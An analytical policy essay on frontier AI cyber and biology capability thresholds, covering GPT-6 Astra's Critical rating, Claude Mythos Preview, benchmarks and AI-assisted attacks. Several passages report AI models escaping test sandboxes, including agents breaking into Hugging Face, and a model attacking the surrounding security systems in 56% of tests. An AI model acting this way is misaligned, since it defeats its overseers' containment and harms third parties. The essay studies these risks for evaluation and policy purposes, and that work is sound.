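| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 38% | 15% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete 10 long attack scenarios | 59% | 27% |

(The SRE-Bench scores allow four attempts at each program. Sol's ExploitBench score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, and Astra's ExploitGym score from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.)

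**ExploitBench and contamination.** The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. All 41 flaws are in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is given a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it. It gets partial credit for steps towards an exploit, and full credit if it runs its own code in any of five attempts. OpenAI thinks some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from memory that was already public.

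A real attacker would use any flaw that worked, but the first route to Critical requires flaws that are still unknown. A flaw with a published fix is useful only against software that nobody has updated.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. It reports that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and used far less text. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Those finds are more relevant to the threshold than the score is, because the threshold requires the model to find a flaw itself, while the test provides one at the start.

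On ExploitGym, a model succeeds only if it runs its own code on the target and a second AI model confirms that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, but many of the tasks may be impossible. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the test creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way. If the same is true of the slightly smaller version that OpenAI used, Astra exploited between 61% and 71% of the exploitable flaws. Epoch AI also notes that the test turns off standard security protections, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could exploit hardened systems.

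Testing hacking directly can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking the ExploitGym test at the time, and OpenAI now runs it without internet access. OpenAI also used the test's hardest tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

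**Attacks on real products.** OpenAI's strongest evidence came from longer laboratory attacks on widely used products. Its experts gave Astra the source code, some common research tools and a goal. The model could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

One target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that could take control of the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The other target was an operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in it and turned one into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers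 and has not named the products.

Astra also did much better than Sol in Irregular's tests, solving 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges compared with Sol's 34. It found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra evaded detection about as often as Sol (52% compared with 51%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

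Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra can't do this kind of work. If it had a 35% chance of solving each one independently, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

### Did Astra meet the definition?

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities. The evidence fits some parts of the threshold's definition much better than others.

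Astra developed working zero-day exploits with almost no human help. The experts' discovery about the first browser was arguably a small intervention, since Astra might otherwise have stopped with an exploit that didn't work on the public version. But Astra still adapted the exploit by itself.

The word "many" is harder to justify. OpenAI describes only two successful attacks on hardened products, one on a browser and one on an operating system. Sandbox Bench adds ten successes against other software, but OpenAI includes that software because its own first layer of defence uses similar components. It says stronger layers lie behind them. Irregular found flaws in several more kinds of product, but none was fully hardened.

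OpenAI and Irregular also seem to disagree about whether Astra can defeat hardened targets at all. They may have meant different things by "hardened", and their test conditions differed, since OpenAI allowed web access and Irregular did not. OpenAI's experts found out only afterwards that their first browser was missing some protections, so even specialists can misjudge how hardened a target is.

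Whether the systems were "critical" depends on how broadly one reads the word. Hospitals and power companies rely on browsers and operating systems, so a flaw in either could let an attacker into critical infrastructure. But the operating-system exploit works only for someone who already has some access to the machine. OpenAI gives industrial and military systems as examples of what a Critical model might endanger, but it reported no attack on either kind before its decision.

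OpenAI's summary of the finding, written for ordinary readers, describes a threshold that is easier to reach than the one in its framework. It describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". It omits the framework's word "critical" and replaces "without human intervention" with a weaker condition that would allow some guidance.

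There is also a case for the second route, because Astra turned a general goal into a working attack on a hardened product. But OpenAI doesn't claim the strategy was new, and compromising one product in a laboratory is only part of attacking an organisation. Astra's 59% success rate in Irregular's long scenarios is better evidence of the ability to attack a whole organisation, but Irregular doesn't describe those targets as fully hardened.

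On a strict reading, OpenAI had not shown that Astra fully met either condition, but it was still right to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI describes only two attacks on products, and both succeeded, so Astra could probably defeat other products of the same kind. Testing "many" of them would have taken time, during which the model would have had weaker protections. However, OpenAI relied on judgment where the evidence was incomplete, and another company could use the same judgment to classify its model below Critical.

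### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, without a cyber threshold to apply. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser without human help. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own software.

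A month later, many security specialists thought the alarm had been excessive, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still had to direct the models and check their work. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had caused no catastrophe.

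In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into an exploit, two abilities that the debate had often mixed together. An attacker who wants to use a zero-day needs both.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploit writing into a single index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was almost certainly ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between the two models. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners,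 and many of the tests were nearly saturated.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, which would probably have turned up more flaws even without a better model.

A fairer comparison would give an older model the same budget and the same code. The closest case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. This suggests that earlier tools had found most of the flaws in curl, but it is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other software may have had many more left to find. The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models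 could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence than the curl case, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

Epoch AI concluded that the leap in writing exploits was real, while the advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Those advantages matter because people have to check each reported flaw before they can fix it. A working exploit also proves that the flaw is real, so the two abilities partly overlap.

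The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view of the model's overall strength, describing it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up when models were already improving rapidly. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to clear all the simulations AISI had at the time. "Clear" seems to mean completing each one at least once, since Epoch AI notes that the model finished the harder of two simulations in three of ten attempts.

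### Would Mythos Preview have been Critical?

Irregular's CyScenarioBench allows a rough comparison between the companies, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores from different developers are comparable.

| Model | Released or announced | Average success | Level under OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% | – |
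| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 27% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% | Critical |

On this test, Mythos Preview was about level with Sol, which OpenAI kept at High. But CSIS's description of what Mythos Preview did in April is close to the first of OpenAI's two routes to Critical, and arguably fits "many" systems better than OpenAI's evidence about Astra does. A model can apparently become very good at exploiting individual products before it can reliably carry out a long attack from start to finish. OpenAI's definition allows for this by requiring only one of the two abilities.

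If Anthropic had used OpenAI's wording, it might have had to call Mythos Preview Critical five months before OpenAI applied the label to Astra. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI later did with Astra, so the lack of a cyber threshold didn't lead to weaker protection in this case. But Anthropic could decide differently next time without breaking any written rule on cyber.

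### The newest results

OpenAI's later models provide more evidence for the parts of the definition that were in doubt in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved customers. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs much of the internet. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, six points more than Astra.

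These large numbers concern many flaws in two products, whereas the Critical threshold is about many systems. A smaller result from Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, may be more relevant. Dragos tested one of OpenAI's less restricted models on a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model found two zero-days in engineering software that manages the settings of protective equipment. This is the kind of critical system that was missing from OpenAI's evidence in September, though the plant was a mock-up.

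One test of a complete attack came from AISI in December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no route planted for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete any of its runs.

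Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newest model's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older Astra's successful runs typically cost $429. Neither model had the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI builds into its public versions.

This is better evidence for the second route to Critical than anything OpenAI published in September, because AISI describes the network as hardened and the models had to devise their own way through it. But a setup error gave both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The test therefore can't show whether they could have broken in from outside, an essential part of a complete attack. AISI also points out that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any security team watching the network. Irregular's finding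 that Astra evaded detection only about half the time suggests this could be a serious obstacle. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor. Both models completed every full run of Zero Energy, so the simulation can now separate them only by cost. Mowshowitz reads the results in OpenAI's system card as a moderate improvement overall, but notes that Irregular's tests showed none. He also reports that AISI placed the model on the frontier for cyber.

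OpenAI also places GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical, the top level of its scale. Mowshowitz suggests perhaps adding a level above Critical. Without one, a future model that could defeat Irregular's seven hardest targets would get the same label as Astra, which defeated none of them.

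## Why cyber is used as the comparison and where it misleads

OpenAI treats biology and cybersecurity as two cases of the same problem. When it announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it said it was applying the same principle it had used in June 2025 to prepare for models approaching High for biology. Others use cyber to predict what will happen in biology. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who expects a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year, meaning a jump in ability like the one in hacking that caused alarm in April. Both uses assume that the two fields are alike in the ways that matter, but they are alike in fewer ways than it first seems.

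### Testing the dangerous act itself

Cyber is usually chosen as the comparison because its tests are better. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told the newspaper that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, added that nobody can test biology from end to end.

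This is right as long as the test environment stays sealed. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and it wasn't the only escape. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A company can usually repair its computers after such an accident, but nobody could count on undoing the harm from an escaped pathogen. The accidents are therefore, if anything, a further argument against direct tests in biology.

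A sealed test also covers only part of an attack. OpenAI's experts watched Astra take control of a browser in a laboratory, but nobody lets a model shut down a working hospital to measure the harm. Biological tests cover only parts of a project too, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or growing a harmless virus, but cyber tests cover much more of the path from a model's output to actual harm.

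### What a model does alone and what a person does with its help

OpenAI can test whether a model meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity without recruiting participants, because that threshold describes what a model does alone. Its High threshold in biology describes what a novice does with a model's help, so testing for it calls for a trial with people.

The contrast depends partly on which thresholds one compares. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also includes a model that does all the work itself. In cyber, the Frontier Model Forum finds that its members have converged on two dangers: attacks that AI carries out alone and significant help for people with little expertise. Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, requires that a model give someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking "material uplift" beyond public research and tools. Taken literally, this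 threshold needs the same kind of trial as a novice threshold in biology.

Developers can often skip that trial in cyber, because a model that can do the whole job alone can do it for anyone who asks. Astra completed 59% of the attempts in Irregular's long attack scenarios. If a beginner would almost never complete one without help, access to Astra without safeguards should raise the beginner's success rate by close to 59 percentage points. The gain could be somewhat less, since the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models they consulted. This shortcut isn't available in biology as long as somebody has to do the laboratory work by hand.

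The shortcut works only when the model succeeds, though. A model that fails on its own may still help an expert a great deal, so a low score on an autonomous test is weak evidence that skilled attackers would gain little from it. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers would use the models, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

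### Counting attacks

Cyber misuse is common enough to count. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. Figures from Japan's privacy regulator show a much more sudden change. The table combines the monthly counts in Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* with the totals in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*.

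| Period | Reported breaches | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

With this many reports, a change in the rate shows up quickly. At September's rate, the regulator would have expected about 162 reports in the first 16 days of October. If reports arrived independently, the actual count would rarely differ from that by more than about 25 by chance.

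Suppose, by contrast, that serious biological attacks happened once a decade on average and AI doubled the rate. The chance of seeing no attack in the next five years would still be 37%. An observer would have to wait around 90 years to have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Researchers can look for signs that appear before attacks. According to the Irish Times, University of Cambridge research published in July found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. Evidence like this shows that violent groups are willing to use AI, but not how much it helped them.

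The Japanese figures are also weaker evidence about AI than they look, because the regulator counts breaches regardless of whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI, but Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecommunications company NTT, stressed in mid-October that nobody had yet confirmed this, although she wouldn't be surprised if it were true (ABC Color, *Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos*, 2026). The 830 reports could also come from far fewer attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, each of which might file its own report.

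Security agencies elsewhere have tied the rise to AI more directly. On 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI didn't name the attackers or the agencies they targeted.

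Even in a field with plenty of incidents, the counts can lag months behind a model's release. Martin wrote in a September article that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC had observed one. Someone relying on incident counts over the summer could reasonably have concluded that the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated.

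The counts also provide little evidence about any particular model. The NCSC largely blames widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A rise in such attacks neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's test results for Astra.

Cyber incidents are frequent enough for forecasters to check their predictions. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems that nobody had updated. Attacks did increase, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers' tools have mostly exploited leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems rather than known software flaws. It took under two years to learn that the forecast was right about the volume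 of attacks but less right about the method, whereas a forecast about biological attacks could stay untested for decades.

But all of these figures describe ordinary breaches, while the thresholds concern catastrophes. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, in The Business Times, reports that hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, which is at most a few percent of the economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe. The two fields are similarly short of data on the level of harm that the frameworks focus on most, because there is no long series of catastrophic cyberattacks to count and no series of engineered pandemics.

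### Fixing software and protecting people

OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC make a similar case in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes how defenders could use AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response.

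Once somebody has written a fix for a piece of software, millions of machines can download it. Biology has no defence that works as quickly. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but manufacturers still had to make billions of doses and health workers had to inject them.

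The difference is real, but smaller than comparing a software fix with a vaccine suggests. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI currently suits attackers better than defenders. An attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defenders often lack one, because the absence of a visible attack doesn't prove that a defence worked. They also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to assess each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

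Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that researchers used AI in the autumn to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language vital to about 70% of the world's websites. The discovery was defence working as intended, but some European governments took websites offline in response. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a run of outages in November, which affected banks and US air traffic control, to organisations rushing out updates to keep ahead of AI threats. Some older industrial equipment is hard to update.

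The same models can therefore find flaws and write fixes for defenders, but they can't take over the slow work of installing those fixes safely. Cyber defence still has an advantage over biological defence here, because an organisation can usually reverse a bad update within days. Nobody can remove a vaccine from the people who have received it, which is one reason vaccine testing takes months.

### How Google DeepMind weighs the two dangers

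Google DeepMind uses this difference between the fields to decide how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft. It recommends a security level for each of its capability thresholds and gives brief reasons.

| | CBRN uplift level 1 | Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for strong security | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a theft or leak could do great damage | Well-resourced states might want the model |
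| Reason against going further | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be very capable thieves | Automated defence and changes in society's behaviour could limit the damage after a theft |
| Recommended level | 2+ | 2+ |

The levels come from RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Google DeepMind's "2+" means level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

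The same protection against theft can make sense for models with dangerous CBRN abilities and models with dangerous cyber abilities, even if the CBRN danger is hard to defend against and the cyber danger is manageable. The risk from theft depends on both how likely the theft is and how much damage it would do. In Google DeepMind's account, theft of a model with dangerous CBRN abilities is less likely but more damaging than theft of one with dangerous cyber abilities. The two risks could well be about equal.

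The reasoning has a gap when one model reaches both thresholds, because a state that steals the model for its hacking abilities also gets its biological abilities. OpenAI's Astra is already such a model, rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology under OpenAI's own definitions.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why this matters. Suppose a model that is dangerous only in biology has a 1% chance of being stolen by people who would misuse it, causing 100 units of damage. A model that is dangerous only in cyber has a 10% chance of being stolen by a state, causing 10 units of damage. The expected damage from each is 1 unit, so these two risks add up to 2 units for a model with both abilities. But the state might also lose control of its copy. If one in five thefts by a state led to the copy reaching people who would misuse the biology, that would add another 2 units (10%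 × 20% × 100). The total of 4 units is four times the expected damage for either threshold alone. Google DeepMind's published reasons take one threshold at a time, so they would leave out the 2 units from the state losing control of its copy.

Google DeepMind's case for cyber also relies on defences that don't fully exist yet. It refers only to the "potential" for automated defence, so Chismon's assessment doesn't contradict it. But someone who stole a model this month would face only the defences that exist now. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that stricter security can also harm innovation, which it mentions, and slower research would delay better defensive tools.

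Google DeepMind also recommends level 2+ for harmful manipulation, for a third set of reasons. Since three separate arguments lead to the same level, the differences between the dangers probably don't affect the recommendation much. Only the thresholds for automating AI research get higher levels.

However, the recommendation covers only theft. Google DeepMind uses a separate review to decide how to protect the public version of a model, so two models with the same security level could have quite different filters and access rules.

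### Legitimate work that looks like misuse

In both fields, a request from a criminal can look exactly like one from a professional. The hacking software behind many of this autumn's attacks began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's own security. The research company Infrawatch has tracked this kind of software on 8,105 machines, some of which presumably belong to honest testers.

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, makes the same point about biology, where the information someone would use to create a bioweapon is also useful for making an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated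 attackers know how to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

As a result, filters block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. In August it retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so, according to Anthropic, professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

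This is probably the closest similarity between the fields, but the solutions don't transfer easily. A security test often differs from a crime only in having the system owner's permission, which a developer can sometimes check. In biology, it is harder to know what someone will do with the result, even if they work for a respectable institution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous material. That seems sensible, though it might not stop an insider like the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

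Blocking legitimate users also does different harm in the two fields. A security team that can't use the best model may leave a flaw open for an attacker who is already using another model. A biologist who can't use it loses research time, which can be very serious if the research would have led to a treatment, but rarely gives an attacker an immediate opening. Wide access for defenders is therefore easier to justify in cyber than in biology, even though the ambiguity is much the same.

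### A working exploit is not yet harm

In May, Google found that a criminal group had used an AI model to discover a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw let the group get past two-factor authentication, the extra check many services require after a password. KURV's *Google Disrupts Hackers Using AI To Exploit An Unknown Weakness* reports that Google alerted the affected company and the police, and disrupted the operation before it did any damage. A developer's test would have counted that exploit as a success for the model, even though it caused no harm.

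Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, urges similar caution about the Astra models' success against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many organisations' real networks, so the test could understate the danger to those organisations.

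Experts disagree about how much attackers have gained from AI in practice. According to the NCSC, the attacks it has seen exploit no new weaknesses, AI agents' tools offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The security company CrowdStrike, however, says in Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* that AI agents let less-skilled hackers carry out attacks once associated with advanced, government-backed groups.

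A Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to attacks, insure against them or make related technology, carried by The Business Times, is also inconclusive. Most reported dramatic increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41% compared with October 2025, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. The companies used different comparison periods, and some counted requests for help instead of actual cases. Requests may exaggerate the rise, because victims call another firm when one turns them away. Security companies can also profit from alarm, although this is equally true of the three that reported less dramatic results.

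The NCSC and CrowdStrike may disagree less than they seem to, because they are using different baselines. The NCSC has in mind the typical attacker, who could already do these things more slowly, while CrowdStrike is thinking of a weaker attacker who couldn't. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security company, says a team of a few people can now attack hundreds of organisations, which is compatible with both views. The number of attacks has grown enormously, but the skill needed for each one may not have changed.

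The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how thresholds should weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one attacker planning something very large. The answer probably depends on the field. A thousand small break-ins can add up to serious economic damage, while a thousand failed attempts to make a pathogen do no comparable damage. But a single successful attempt could be worse than all the break-ins together. For biology, it therefore matters most whether AI raises the chance of success above almost nothing, and evidence that AI makes hacking cheaper doesn't show whether it does.

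Cyber specialists still disagree about how much AI helps attackers in practice, even though investigators have thousands of incidents to study and Epoch AI has reviewed the tests in detail. Biologists have almost no incidents to study, so they shouldn't expect to settle the equivalent question in their field any sooner.

### Whether progress in code predicts progress in the laboratory

Chismon's point about clear signals may also explain why AI has advanced so fast at hacking. A model can run an exploit, see it fail and try again within seconds, and a developer can train it on millions of such attempts. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and may never learn why. If the quick feedback that makes cyber easy to test also drives progress, we should expect slower improvement in laboratory work, and cyber is a poor guide to it.

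The evidence so far fits this explanation, since the models in Active Site's trial did far better at answering written questions than at helping beginners in the laboratory. Biology done on a computer is more like programming, so progress in hacking may be a better guide to progress in tasks such as analysing genetic data than to progress in growing a virus.

Amodei draws a more urgent lesson from cyber. He said in June that the industry had benefited from seeing these abilities arrive there first, and that the sciences would need vetted access too. Anthropic went further in August, writing that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift in biology, with capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". No published laboratory trial appears to have tested that claim. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, thinks scientists don't yet agree on how large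 the biological risk is, but that they and policymakers are unprepared for it either way.

The best evidence for the urgent view is how quickly the cyber tests went out of date, from OpenAI's retired hacking exercises to the network that the UK AI Security Institute had expected no model released in 2026 to beat. These cases show that a developer can lose its means of measuring an ability within months, while still believing that it has time. They don't show that models are about to become good at guiding laboratory work.

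This warning applies more strongly to biology than to cyber because a new laboratory trial takes much longer to set up than a new hacking target. If a developer starts such a trial only after its biology questions stop giving useful results, it could spend a year releasing models without good evidence of what they enable beginners to do.

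## How test results become a decision about a model

A developer that lacks good evidence about a model still has to decide how strongly to protect it. The developer can add protections only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed a threshold, or add them unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. Both rules would lead to the same decision if the tests were decisive, but they often lead to different decisions with the tests that exist for biology.

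Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could seriously help a novice make a weapon. It gives the model a troubleshooting test that 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would pass. The chance that the model is dangerous rises only to 23% if it passes, and falls to 6% if it fails. A developer that protects a model only when it has proof of danger would leave this one unprotected either way, while a developer that protects a model unless it has proof of safety would protect this one if it passed and might do so even if it failed.

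The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that the protections would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the protections. They are worth having when:

p × H > C

If H is ten times C, the developer should protect any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. That includes the model if it passed the test but not if it failed. If H is a thousand times C, the cutoff drops to 0.1%, and almost every capable model would need the protections. A pandemic could kill millions, which is a strong reason to demand proof of safety. But C isn't small either, because the protections obstruct medical research that could save lives.

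### Precautionary decisions in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed its weapons threshold but could no longer clearly rule this out. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt alone could trigger the protections. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without them.

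OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. In June, OpenAI had said that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and that it had already put early versions of the protections on models below that level, such as o3. Using them early let the company fix faults in its filters and human review before it depended on them.

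GPT-6 Astra's High classification in September 2026 was precautionary too, and OpenAI left open that laboratory studies might reverse it. A study that could do so would have to be very large. Suppose the model makes no difference and 6.6% of beginners succeed at a task either way, which was the success rate in Active Site's internet-only group. Using the formula that set the size of that trial, researchers would need about 305 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five percentage points. That is about four times as many as in Active Site's trial, and the developer would probably have released a stronger model by the time the results came out. The precautionary rule therefore makes it much easier for a model to enter the High category than to leave it.

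For novel weapons, Anthropic now seems to accept a lower burden of proof. Its current policy calls for the company to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. The policy calls for a strong safety argument only for models that have already crossed it, and only as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold but conceded that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The 2024 rule would have required an affirmative case that Mythos 5 was far enough from the threshold, which would have been hard to make given that concession.

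### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic's old policy attached required protections to each threshold and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It commits to describing in them the threats it considers, the evidence about its models and the protections in use. It then rates the remaining risk, both for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

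The thresholds still exist, and Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach CB-1. But for more serious dangers, Anthropic now treats crossing a threshold as part of an argument about risk rather than a reason to stop.

The best defence of the change is that the old commitment gave Anthropic bad incentives. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly protections or even to pause. The company could have kept the promise and used an exception for competitors to escape it, but that would have given it a reason to play down how much danger its own model added. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to keep a commitment it won't follow. They also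 welcome that the reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

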